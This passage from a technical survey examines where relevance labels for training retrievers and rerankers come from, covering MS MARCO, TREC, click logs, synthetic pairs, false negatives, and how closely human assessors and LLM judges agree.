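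Huang and colleagues tested this by training retrievers on MS MARCO and changing only the negatives. They measured whether each retriever preferred human-written passages or a language model's rewrites of them, on a scale from 1 (all human) to −1 (all rewrites). The average score was −0.023 when the negatives were other queries' labelled passages, which share the same style, −0.097 when one hard negative was added per query, and −0.109 with a hard negative alone. The formula predicts this order. However, changing the negatives also makes the task harder or easier, and the retriever with the weakest preference was worse at finding relevant documents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of style.

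### Rerankers learn an average too

A reranker often learns from one query and one document at a time, by predicting the label $y$, which is 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. If a share $\eta$ of labellers call the document relevant and the model outputs $r$, the average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\eta\log r-(1-\eta)\log(1-r)$$

Its derivative is zero at $r=\eta$, so the best output is the share of labellers who said yes. Write $u$ for the person behind the query, and suppose that everyone judges every document. Then

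$$r^*(q,d)=P(y=1\mid q,d)=\sum_u P(u\mid q)\,P(y=1\mid q,d,u)$$

This is the probability of a relevant label, averaged over everyone who might have typed the query. It is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. When hired labellers judge relevance for someone else's query, the average is over their guesses about who typed it.

### Putting the user into the input

More labels can't fix this, because a function of the query and document alone can't return two orders for the same query. More input can. If $c$ stands for what the system knows about the user, the best score becomes

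$$s^*(q,c,d)=\log\frac{p(d\mid q,c)}{p(d)}+C(q,c)$$

Suppose the user has told the agent that she programs factory controllers. If 95% of such users mean ladder logic and the negatives are the same as before, B now scores higher than A by $\ln 19$, about 2.94. A still ranks first for someone planning a career.

But the context also has to be in the training examples, and the labels have to vary with it. If the labellers never saw the context, then $p(d\mid q,c)=p(d\mid q)$ and the best score doesn't depend on $c$. Adding a description of the user to the input of an existing retriever may help somewhat because of the retriever's general language ability, but the retriever won't have learned from the labels how to use the description.

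### How far real models are from the optimum

No real training set has enough labels to show an 80/20 split for one query. Of the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, 94% have a single labelled passage. For "ladder move", that passage is A, so the data doesn't show that opinion is divided. The retriever can learn about the split only from similar queries.

An embedding retriever also has limited capacity because it has to express every ratio through the angle between two vectors, so a reranker can probably come closer to its optimum.

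Pretraining also still affects a retriever's preferences after it is trained on relevance labels. Huang and colleagues took three encoders that had been pretrained on text without relevance labels and trained them all on MS MARCO in the same way. On the queries from TREC's 2020 deep learning track, their scores on the scale above went from 0.275, 0.190 and 0.389, all in favour of human text, to 0.121, 0.022 and −0.178. All three scores fell, so the labels had an effect, but the retrievers still had different preferences after training on the same labels.

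The formulas therefore describe what the labels push a model towards. How much that matters depends on who did the labelling.

### Cranfield and TREC assessors

The Cranfield collection of the 1960s had unusually well-informed labellers. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the project, asked researchers who had published papers in aeronautics for the questions behind their research and had them grade documents on a five-point scale. The top grade meant a complete answer, and the next meant that the research would have been impracticable or taken considerable extra work without the document. The researchers were therefore judging situational relevance from within the situation itself. Students had already gone through the collection of 1,400 documents for candidates, so probably few relevant ones went unjudged.

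Cleverdon (1970), in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, recalculated the results for 19 indexing schemes with three new sets of relevance judgements. Each new ranking of the schemes correlated with the original at 0.921 or higher. This is reassuring for comparing systems but less so for training them, because a model learns from the individual labels, which can change a good deal while the order of the systems stays the same.

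At TREC, the assessor also writes the topic, but for a largely imaginary task. *English Relevance Judgements*, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, tells assessors to imagine they are writing a report on the subject. They label a document relevant if they would use any information from it, however little, and not relevant otherwise. The written topic also specifies what counts as relevant. One topic in the lecture notes *Test Collections* covers petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands and excludes documents on exploration in continental South America.

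The assessor imagines writing a report, which comes close to what a research agent does, since it often writes one. But no one will read the imaginary report or base a decision on it, so in practice the labels capture topical relevance.

TREC assessors can't read a whole collection. *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* describes how they judge only a pool of the top documents from each competing system, usually 100 per system. Soboroff, in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*, warns that in very large collections the labels become sparse and may unfairly favour some kinds of system. TREC also labels only dozens of topics at a time, enough to test a retriever but far too few to train one from scratch.

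### MS MARCO: an editor's choice from Bing's ten passages

Developers trained retrieval components on *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), which contains 1,010,916 questions from Bing's search logs. For each question, a Bing system picked about ten passages from web pages. A crowdsourced editor read the question and passages, wrote an answer using only those passages, and marked the ones they had used. These marks became the relevance labels.

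For each question, the editors saw ten of the collection's 8,841,823 passages. They saw them in Bing's order, which may have favoured those at the top, and did not have to mark every passage that contained an answer or find the best one. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) explains that every passage is in the collection because Bing had returned it for one of the original questions. Editors could therefore mark a passage relevant only after Bing's ranking system had selected it.

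The editor also didn't know who had asked the question. One question was "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada" (OSAP is student aid in Ontario). According to one passage, applicants must be citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. An editor can see that this answers the question, but a student on a study permit needs to know where else to find money, and a "relevant" label can't reflect that. Bajaj and colleagues add that editors sometimes struggled with questions in fields they didn't know.

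MS MARCO labels record that someone other than the user could write an answer from the passage. This is narrower than topical relevance, since many passages on the right subject contain no answer, but it doesn't show that the passage was useful to the user.

### Missing labels

When two passages answer a question equally well but the editor saw only one, researchers call the other a false negative. In the contrastive formula, that passage has $p(d\mid q)=0$, so its ideal score is minus infinity. Real models never reach that score, because the two passages resemble each other and the model can't lower one's score without affecting the other's. *ARHN* (2026) describes the result as conflicting gradients, where training pushes the model away from relevant text.

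Arabzadeh and colleagues measured how often there was a better passage than the labelled one. For all 6,980 development queries, they compared the labelled passage with the one a neural ranking system ranked first. The two were the same for 1,868 queries. For the other 5,112, crowdsourced workers saw both passages side by side and chose the one that "best answers the question". They preferred the system's passage 58.6% of the time. These workers made mistakes too. When the system had ranked the labelled passage first, about a third of them preferred the passage it ranked second. But careless choices would move the result towards 50%, so they can't explain the majority for the system's passages.

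For a query about the steps of a waltz, workers preferred a general description to the labelled passage, which refers to a missing diagram and gives only the leader's steps. For "ladder move", they preferred B, the programming passage, to the labelled A. Neither label is exactly wrong, since preferring one passage doesn't make the other irrelevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues also quote MS MARCO's organisers, who worried that improvements might be real only for users with "exactly the same quirks as the MS MARCO labels".

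The creators of RocketQA, a retriever from 2020, found that 70% of the unlabelled passages they checked near the top of its rankings were relevant. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives in whole training sets. They had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, check each query's hard negatives, then had the stronger GPT-4o check the queries that GPT-4o-mini flagged. Running both models cost about $3,300.

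| Training set | Queries | Share with at least one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 67% |
| FiQA (questions on finance) | 5,500 | 33% |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 58,568 | 33% |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 29,096 | 12% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two passages) | 84,516 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 3% |

These shares come from their counts. They report up to 56% for MS MARCO in the text and don't explain the difference, but even the lower figure is more than half of the queries in the most widely used training set.

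Changing the false negatives to positives and retraining raised nDCG on human-labelled test collections by 0.7 points out of 100 for one retriever and 1.4 for another. An earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (2025), also reports that merely deleting the false negatives helped the smaller retriever less and the larger one not at all. On seven test collections unrelated to the training data, relabelling raised the smaller retriever's score from 0.425 to 0.445. People labelled those collections, so the retriever hadn't simply learned to match GPT-4o's judgements.

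However, relabelling changes whose judgement the retriever learns. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with three human assessors, and it makes odd mistakes. For a question asking which of *Latin Mass Magazine* and *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. Thakur and colleagues left the original positives unchanged because a human assessor may have different preferences from a language model.

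They also discarded any query with more than seven false negatives, because it was probably ambiguous. That is sensible for cleaning data, but who is asking matters most for some ambiguous queries, and discarding them leaves the retriever with fewer examples of different documents being right for different people. For "ladder move", B is a false negative for a programmer but a true negative for someone planning a career.

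### Clicks

Searchers also label documents, unintentionally, when they click on a result or stay on a page. Their advantage over hired labellers is that they know what they want. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that usefulness is hard to observe directly, so web search engines came to infer it from clicks, time spent on a page and behaviour over a session.

A click, though, is a judgement of the title and snippet, made before the person has read the document. It also depends on where the result appeared, which researchers call position bias. A common model multiplies two probabilities:

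$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{person looks at rank }k)\times P(\text{person clicks, having looked})$$

Suppose everyone looks at the result at rank 1 and a quarter of people look at the result at rank 4. Result A is at rank 1, and 30% of those who see it click. Result B is at rank 4, and 60% of those who see it click. Out of 100 searches, A gets 30 clicks and B gets 15. A retriever trained on raw clicks would learn that A is twice as relevant as B, even though people who see B are twice as likely to click it. The retriever would then keep A at the top, where A collects more clicks.

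Dividing each count by the chance that people looked gives 30 for A and 60 for B, which restores the right ratio. The operator has to estimate how often people look at each rank, for example by occasionally swapping results at random. The correction can't help a document that never appeared on the results page. It also doesn't fix the 80/20 problem if the operator pools clicks by query, because clicks from the career-minded majority still outnumber those from the programmers.

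Time spent on a page is ambiguous as well. Someone who leaves after ten seconds may have found a phone number or given up.

Searchers' clicks may have only a limited influence on the retrievers in AI agents. MS MARCO's questions come from a search log, but editors produced its labels. Clicks may still have had an indirect influence if Bing's passage system had learned from them. They may have more influence on the commercial search engines that some agents call directly, but the operators don't publish their training data. Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the searcher's clicks with the agent's own record of which documents it opened.

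### Labels from datasets built for something else

Many labels come from datasets that researchers built to test reading or reasoning. In SQuAD, as Bajaj and colleagues describe, crowdsourced workers started from a chosen stretch of text and wrote a question that it answers. The workers already had the answer, so they weren't asking because they wanted to know it. Their questions tend to reuse words from the passage, so a retriever can do well on these pairs by matching words.

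Sometimes a program labels the passages instead of a person. It takes a question with a known answer, searches a collection, and labels as relevant the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer. If the question is when the National Hockey League began, a passage about the Russian Revolution might be labeled relevant because it contains the answer, 1917.

HotpotQA's labels mark the passages someone used to build each question. One question asks which park contains the Wild Beast roller coaster and a 20-acre water park. The labelled passages describe the roller coaster and the park, Canada's Wonderland. A passage about the water park also names Canada's Wonderland as its location, so it would help someone answer the question, but it went into the training data as a hard negative. Thakur and colleagues count it as a false negative.

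Other datasets use "relevant" for different relations. In ArguAna, a relevant document is a counterargument to the query. In FEVER, it is evidence for checking a claim. SciDocs treats a paper as relevant to another that cites it. If a model is trained on a mix of these datasets, the labels reward matching the query's subject in some cases and opposing its conclusion in others. An instruction can specify which relation applies, but only if the developer supplies one.

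Training on fewer datasets can improve a retriever. Thakur and colleagues removed eight of the 15 datasets in a popular training collection, and the retriever's nDCG rose from 0.519 to 0.529.

### Queries and labels from language models

The newest embedding models depend much less on human labels. To create the 150 million synthetic pairs used to train Qwen3 Embedding, Alibaba's developers gave a language model a document and several personas from a library of fictional characters. The model chose a persona who might be interested in the document, a question type and a difficulty level, then wrote a query from that persona's point of view. The developers treated the document as relevant to the query because the model had written the query from it.

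In a second stage, the developers used about 7 million labelled pairs from existing datasets, including MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and about 12 million of the synthetic pairs. They kept only synthetic pairs in which the query and document had a cosine similarity above 0.7, so an embedding model helped determine the labels for the next embedding model. The filter probably removes pairs in which the document is useful but doesn't resemble the query, like the laboratory study on kidneys in the anticoagulant search.

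The training loss includes another automatic judgement, which excludes a negative as a likely false negative if it scores more than 0.1 above the positive. This is a reasonable way to deal with missing labels, but it means that the model's current scores determine which evidence against them is ignored.

Personas make the queries more varied, but the retriever receives the query without the persona. Two personas who use the same words therefore get the same ranking, just as the programmer and the career planner do. Personas also don't read the document to find out whether it helped.

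Thakur and colleagues report that for Gecko and Gemini Embedding, Google's developers also used a language model to reconsider which passage is the best positive for each synthetic query and to pick better hard negatives. The best positive may not be the passage the query was generated from. Language models have been less successful at writing the negatives themselves. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, retrievers trained on negatives written by four language models did worse across ten test collections than retrievers trained on negatives mined from real documents. A 14-billion-parameter model also wrote more useful negatives than a 30-billion-parameter one.

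Only clicks and the Cranfield labels come from people with a real need of their own. Cranfield is far too small to train a modern retriever, and clicks are the hardest labels for outsiders to inspect.

| Lineage | Labeller | What the labeller had to go on | Kind of relevance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield | Authors of research papers | Their own research question | Situational |
| TREC | The person who wrote the topic | A written topic and an imagined report | Topical, with some regard to use |
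| MS MARCO | A hired editor, after Bing's selection | An anonymous question and about ten passages | Topical, limited to passages that contain an answer |
| Click logs | Searchers | Titles and snippets in ranked order | Situational as it appears before reading, distorted by position |
| Question-answering datasets | The question's writer, or a program that matches answers | A passage or answer known in advance | Topical, limited to passages that contain the known answer |
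| ArguAna, FEVER, SciDocs | Depends on the dataset | An argument, a claim or a citation | A special relation: opposes, helps to check, is cited by |
| Relabelled hard negatives | GPT-4o | The query, the labelled passage and up to 25 others | Topical, as a language model judges it |
| Synthetic pairs | A language model, with a similarity filter | A document and an imagined reader | Topical, limited to documents that resemble the query |

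## How far people and language models agree on what is relevant

A training label usually records one judgement by one labeller. If a different labeller would have chosen differently, a retriever trained on that label learns something about the labeller as well as the document. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured how often labellers disagree, first by comparing people with each other and more recently by comparing people with LLM judges (large language models prompted to assign relevance labels).

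### How often two people agree

Disagreement over relevance ended the first evaluation of search systems. Saracevic describes a study, published by Gull in 1956, in which two organisations with rival indexing methods searched the same 15,000 documents for the same 98 requests. Each decided for itself which results were relevant. One counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but many of the documents were different. After going through each other's lists, the two groups still agreed on only 30.9%. According to Saracevic, evaluators learned from this never to use more than one judge per query.

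Most later studies found a similar level of overlap between judges. Overlap is the number of documents that all the judges called relevant, as a share of those that at least one judge did. Saracevic puts it at around 30% in general, though experts working in laboratory conditions have reached 80% or more. It falls with each added judge. People who know less about a subject also tend to judge more documents relevant.

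An overlap of 30% sounds worse than it is, because it leaves out all the documents that everyone rejected. Suppose two people judge 100 documents, each calls ten of them relevant, and five of the ten are the same. They gave the same answer on 90 documents, yet their overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

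Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge picked ten documents at random, which is $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$. Kappa is therefore 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, warn that kappa can understate agreement when most documents are irrelevant, because it attributes real agreement to chance.

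Much of the disagreement is over borderline documents. In one study that Saracevic reviews, nine master's students rejudged 5,271 TREC documents on a four-point scale. They rejected 25% of the documents that TREC's assessors had called relevant and rated another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted 1% of those the assessors had rejected. In another study, students who ran their own searches on TREC topics picked out 45% of the relevant documents but 83% of the highly relevant ones.

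### Voorhees's experiments on changing the assessor

If judges disagree this much, a comparison of search systems might depend on who did the judging. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that researchers had hardly studied this. Ellen Voorhees of NIST then studied it and found very high correlations between system rankings based on different assessors' labels (Voorhees, 1998).

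Saracevic describes two of the experiments. In the first, two new assessors rejudged up to 400 documents for each of 49 topics. The topic's author had judged half of those documents relevant. The overlap among the author and the two new assessors was 30%. In the second, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics, and their overlap with TREC's own assessors was 33%. Voorhees used the different sets of labels to score 33 retrieval methods in the first experiment and 74 in the second. The ranking of the methods barely changed in either experiment.

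Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how well two rankings match. It is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that the rankings disagree on the order of about five pairs.

The rankings stay much the same when the assessors change because each system's score is an average across topics. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. An assessor who interprets one topic unusually helps some systems on that topic, but unusual judgments on other topics will probably help their rivals. Cleverdon's rankings of indexing schemes had also stayed much the same when the judges changed.

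The exceptions that Saracevic lists fit this explanation. One study compared six ways of representing documents using four sets of labels, and found no noticeable difference on average but many on individual queries. Another had only seven queries, and the order of its two techniques depended on the labels. The order of systems also changed when Voorhees counted only highly relevant documents. A person with a question or an agent partway through a task has one query rather than fifty, so a stable average doesn't help much if the label for that query reflects an unusual reading.

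### Four auditors at a Brazilian court

*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) shows how much expert judges can differ when nobody tells them what the searcher wanted. Its 46 queries come from the search logs of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, and some were rewritten as fuller phrases. Four of the court's auditors, who had helped to curate its regulations, graded 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant.

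All the auditors who judged a pair gave it the same grade in 54% of cases. They differed by one grade on 28% of pairs, which Fernandes and colleagues call weak disagreement. They disagreed strongly on the remaining 18%, where at least one auditor said "relevant" and another said "irrelevant". Most of the agreement was on irrelevant documents. Excluding the 360 pairs that everyone judged irrelevant, the auditors disagreed strongly on a third of the rest and unanimously called only 15% relevant.

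One query was "regimento interno" (rules of procedure). The court and its training institute each have their own, and later acts have amended both. One auditor might accept all of these documents, another might give the amendments only a partial grade, and a third might reject everything about the institute. Kappa between pairs of auditors, weighted so that larger disagreements count more, ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fernandes and colleagues had asked the auditors to interpret each query for themselves, and they attribute part of the disagreement to legitimate differences in how auditors read ambiguous queries.

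### The case for language models as judges

The modern case for LLM judges began in 2024, when Thomas and colleagues used feedback from real searchers to choose the combination of language model and prompt that best matched those searchers' preferences. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that the chosen judge was about as good as human assessors at identifying strong systems and difficult queries. Most later LLM judges have not been checked against the preferences of the people who typed the queries.

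Also in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues released UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance assessor used at Bing. They tested it on 77 sets of results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC. UMBRELA's labels ranked the submissions much as human labels did, and having people help with the labelling didn't noticeably improve the match. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the automatic labels could replace human ones for comparing systems. However, the human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, also note that the correlations between the human and UMBRELA rankings were lower on individual topics.

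Fernandes and colleagues ran a similar test on the court's regulations. They had three language models grade the same 812 pairs, used each judge's labels to rank 15 retrieval systems, and compared each ranking with the one from the auditors' average grades. These are the results when the models gave a grade without first explaining it:

| Judge | Share of pairs called irrelevant | Average distance from the auditors' mean grade | Tau with nDCG | Tau with recall |
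|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 67% | | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Auditor 2 | 67% | | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Auditor 3 | 57% | | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Auditor 4 | 62% | | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Voorhees treats rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent and sees noticeable differences below 0.8. By that standard, GPT-5 mini was a good judge for nDCG, and every model did better than two of the four auditors. This supports using a language model when the alternative is a single human judge. But the comparison disadvantages those two auditors because they left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, and missing labels distort recall in particular. The comparison also used only 46 queries, and eight of the 15 systems were versions of BM25.

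The models disagreed with the auditors much more about individual documents. GPT-5 mini rated about half of the 360 unanimously rejected pairs as at least partially relevant. DeepSeek made the smallest errors of the three models but produced the worst ranking by nDCG. When it had to give a reason before each grade, its tau rose to 0.92, although its average error grew slightly. How well a judge ranks systems is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its individual labels are.

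### Inflated grades, long passages and query words

Yu and colleagues examined this leniency in four small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The models graded passages that TREC's assessors had already graded from 0 to 3. Depending on the model and the year of the collection, the models' grades were higher than the assessors' for 45% to 67% of passages and lower for only 5% to 12%. Most of the inflation was mild, with an irrelevant passage getting a 1 or a 2. The models were about as confident in their wrong grades as in their right ones, so a developer couldn't find the wrong grades by looking for low confidence.

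Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The model's choice changed in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When it chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. These models can often tell a good passage from a bad one, but presentation order can change their choice. Saracevic reports a milder order effect in people, who are more likely to accept documents they see early.

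To find out what raised the grades, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the passages and kept only the versions that it confirmed had the same meaning. Switching sentences between active and passive voice had little effect. Summarizing a passage lowered its grade, while expanding it raised low grades but sometimes lowered high ones.

In another test they put one new sentence at the start of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence did one of three things:

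- answered the question in other words, by explaining that these "orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives
- mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words appearing together, which answers nothing
- repeated the query

Passages that contained the answer in other words usually earned a 1 or a 2, which is arguably fair because the rest of the passage was about something else. Passages that only repeated the query should have earned a 0, yet Gemma gave most of them the top grade. Mistral and Qwen were less easily misled. The uninformative sentence also raised some grades, though Qwen still mostly gave a 0. These judges share a weakness with keyword matching, and a website's owner could exploit it by filling pages with likely queries.

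*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) found a weaker connection with query words. For irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the probability of relevance that Llama-3.1-8B gave each article had rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.28 with the article's BM25 score. But these were the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highest, so most of them probably already contained the query's words. That leaves less variation in the presence of query words than in an experiment that adds them.

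### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Saha and colleagues also checked whether models accept documents for the same reasons as people. They used test collections whose assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each article, and nothing else. They showed a language model six examples, then asked it to extract the relevant text from articles that the assessors had accepted.

On the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini extracted 72% of the text that the assessors had highlighted, but 38% of what it extracted was text they had left out. Llama-3.1-8B often extracted far too much. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several places, and precision tended to be low when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Two people would probably not highlight exactly the same text either, so 100%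 agreement isn't a realistic standard. Even so, a model can give an article the same label as an assessor but base it on a different paragraph.

Language models differ in how leniently they judge relevance. When Saha and colleagues asked for a yes or no, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 90% of the relevant articles from 2009 but rejected only 30% of the highest-ranked irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini rejected 81% of those irrelevant articles but accepted only 57% of the relevant ones. Replacing one judge with the other would change what a retriever learns, even with the same queries and documents.

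Most of the judges in these studies are small or older models, and stronger ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Mohtadi and Demartini studied a mix of models that included GPT-4o. They grouped similar pairs of queries and documents and found that the models' disagreements with people were concentrated in certain groups, often involving ambiguous queries, requests for definitions or questions about policy. Because these errors are concentrated, more labels of the same kind wouldn't average them out.

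### A judge given a persona

If relevance depends on who is asking, a developer might tell the LLM judge whose needs to consider. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) added a persona to UMBRELA's prompt and tested six language models. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the model might act as a single parent whose child is stressed by exams or, as a deliberate mismatch, a designer of nightclub interiors. Other personas were evidence checkers or professional raters of search results.

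The personas mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient, and rarely changed a judgment from relevant to irrelevant. With the four larger models, tau between the resulting system rankings and the human ranking never fell below 0.85. With the smallest Llama model, it fell as low as 0.63, and one system moved 32 places. On one of the two collections, systems moved an average of 5.2 places with this judge, compared with 0.8 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

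Giving a model a well-matched persona didn't reliably bring its labels closer to those of human assessors. On the same collection, a persona with suitable skills improved Qwen-2.5-72B's agreement with the assessors on 69% of queries, while one with unsuitable skills improved it on 74%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20% and 26%. If the models had been judging as the people in the personas would, the match should have mattered. However, the assessors weren't those people, so we can't tell from their labels whether a real parent would have agreed with the simulated one. The judges also read summaries of about 80 tokens, which may have left out details that matter to some readers but not others.

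### When the ranker is also the judge

Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that the model that writes a test's relevance labels sets a ceiling on the performance the test can measure. For example, if the organisers use UMBRELA to write the labels and a team uses the same language model and prompt for its reranker, the reranker will get an almost perfect score because its rankings match the labels, even if people dislike the results. A better system would lose points wherever it disagreed with UMBRELA's labels.

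Researchers call this problem circularity. Clarke and Dietz (2024) raised it in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can’t replace human relevance assessment* as one objection to replacing TREC's assessors with UMBRELA. They also argue that an evaluation must above all distinguish between the best systems. A high tau can come mostly from telling good systems from bad ones, which is easy. Saha and colleagues cite experiments in which tau dropped to about 0.51 when only the 20 best systems were compared.

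Ranking and judging are similar enough tasks for one model to do both. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) turned three families of reranker into judges and found that most established findings about reranking also held for judging. It also noted that many researchers had warned of circularity but few had measured it. Mohtadi and Demartini report that one study that did measure it, by Balog and colleagues in 2025, found that LLM judges favour rankers that use language models. Yu and colleagues cite the same study as finding no general preference for text written by language models, so the bias seems to concern what the rankers select.

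Fernandes and Pereira used a single model, Jev, as both judge and reranker. Jev makes structured decisions, such as choosing a grade, rather than writing text. As a judge, it produced rankings of systems that closely matched those based on the existing labels, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 on two collections labelled by experts. As a reranker, it raised nDCG from 0.333 to 0.633 on a set of web passages labelled by a language model, and from 0.356 to 0.403 on the court's regulations, which the auditors had labelled.

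The gain was therefore much larger where a machine had supplied the labels, as we would expect if the evaluation were circular. But the web passages were also shorter, and Jev reordered 1,000 candidates per query there, against 100 for the regulations, so the comparison can't separate these causes. The labels also didn't come from Jev itself. Still, Fernandes and colleagues note that when people checked a sample of the labels for the web passages, kappa was only 0.31. It is unclear how much of the gain a human searcher would notice.

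Defenders of LLM judges reply that evaluators can avoid this circularity. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which automates the grading of written reports, uses a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the text and bases its questions on source documents. In a test designed to expose circularity, this combination protected the scores from it. This answers the objection insofar as it concerns a model's preference for its own output.

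Agreement between language models is less convincing when models from different companies share the same tendencies. In the tests on the court's regulations, kappa was at least 0.63 between any two LLM judges, but at most 0.53 between an LLM judge and an auditor. A second model may therefore confirm the first one's mistakes. Asking a person to check the labels has a similar problem. For a collection of the court's decisions, an expert reviewed a language model's labels and agreed with all of them. The developers suspected confirmation bias, since reviewers tend to accept a proposed label unless it is obviously wrong.

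### Good enough to compare systems, but not to train them

Labels that rank systems correctly can still be poor training targets, because a bias can cancel out when an evaluator compares two systems but not when a retriever learns from the labels. Suppose a judge gives document $d$ the grade

$$y(d)=r(d)+\beta\,x(d)$$

where $r(d)$ is the grade it deserves, $x(d)$ is 1 if the document repeats the query's words and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is the undeserved bonus for repeating them. Now compare the average grades of the documents that systems $A$ and $B$ return:

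$$\bar y_A-\bar y_B=(\bar r_A-\bar r_B)+\beta(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)$$

If both systems return such documents equally often, the last term is zero. For example, if the bonus is half a grade and 40% of each system's results repeat the query, both averages are 0.2 too high, but the difference between the systems is correct.

A retriever trained on the same labels learns to predict $y$, including the bonus. It will rank a document that deserves 1.0 but repeats the query above one that deserves 1.3 and doesn't repeat it, because the first has a label of 1.5. Once the retriever has learned the bias, it also no longer cancels out when two retrievers are compared. If 80% of the new retriever's results repeat the query, the judge inflates its average by 0.4 and its rival's by 0.2. The new retriever would then appear to have improved by 0.2 of a grade even if its results were no better.

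Adding half a grade to every document would do no harm in either use, because the documents would stay in the same order. Uniform leniency is therefore less of a problem than grades that depend on length or repeated words. Random mistakes also matter less, because a retriever trained on many similar examples can average them out. People can have systematic biases too, and a retriever will learn any that its labellers share.

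The agreement studies don't show how large this effect is in practice, because they didn't train retrievers on the labels they examined. The effect can be smaller than the benefit of filling in missing labels, so a biased label can be better than none. When Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel false negatives in training data, the resulting retrievers did better on collections that people had labelled. A tau of 0.9 isn't evidence either way, because it is calculated without checking whether individual documents are labelled correctly.

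### When both judges miss what the user wanted

A person and a language model can agree perfectly on what is relevant and still be wrong about what the searcher wanted. The auditors never learned why anyone had typed "regimento interno". If all four had decided that it meant the court's own rules, and a language model had agreed, kappa would be 1 for that query, but an employee who wanted the training institute's rules would still get the wrong document.

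A few studies have compared outside judges' relevance judgments with those of the people who asked. In a 1994 study reviewed by Saracevic, students and librarians rejudged 20 of the original users' documents for each of two topics. They agreed with the users on 57% of the documents for one topic and 72% for the other. Two topics are too few to give a general rate, but developers need this comparison, and it requires asking users what helped them.

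When an agent searches for a user, the person or model judging relevance may not see the user's own words. In the anticoagulant search, a cardiologist and a language model shown only the sub-query could agree completely that the dosing table was a side issue, even if the user needed it. A retriever trained on their labels would learn to rank the table below the general guideline.

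## Tests of what trained retrievers and rerankers prefer

A retriever may not learn everything its labels reward, and it can have preferences that no labeller expressed. Researchers look for these preferences by changing one thing at a time and seeing how the ranking changes, much like the tests suggested for the anticoagulant search.

Most of these experiments compare a model's scores for two documents. Some keep the query fixed and use documents that differ in a single feature, such as length. If both documents answer the query equally well, a consistent gap between their scores is a preference based on that feature. Others keep the documents fixed and change the query's meaning by altering only a few words, so that the worse document becomes the better one and the ranking should reverse.

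A preference found in a pair test may come from the relevance labels, pretraining, or the architecture. To find out which, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one of these.

### Short documents, early answers and matching names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, such as the publisher of a video game. They turned each fact into a question and found the one sentence that answered it. They could then move that sentence, or change the text around it, without changing the answer. Over 250 questions per test, embedding retrievers preferred:

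- the answer sentence alone to the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- an article with the answer at the beginning to one with the answer at the end
- a document that used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" in both, to one that used "United States"
- a document that kept repeating the name in the question to one that mentioned it once

The preferences were strong. In the test of names, the average score gap was about one standard deviation for both Dragon+ and a version of Meta's Contriever trained on MS MARCO.

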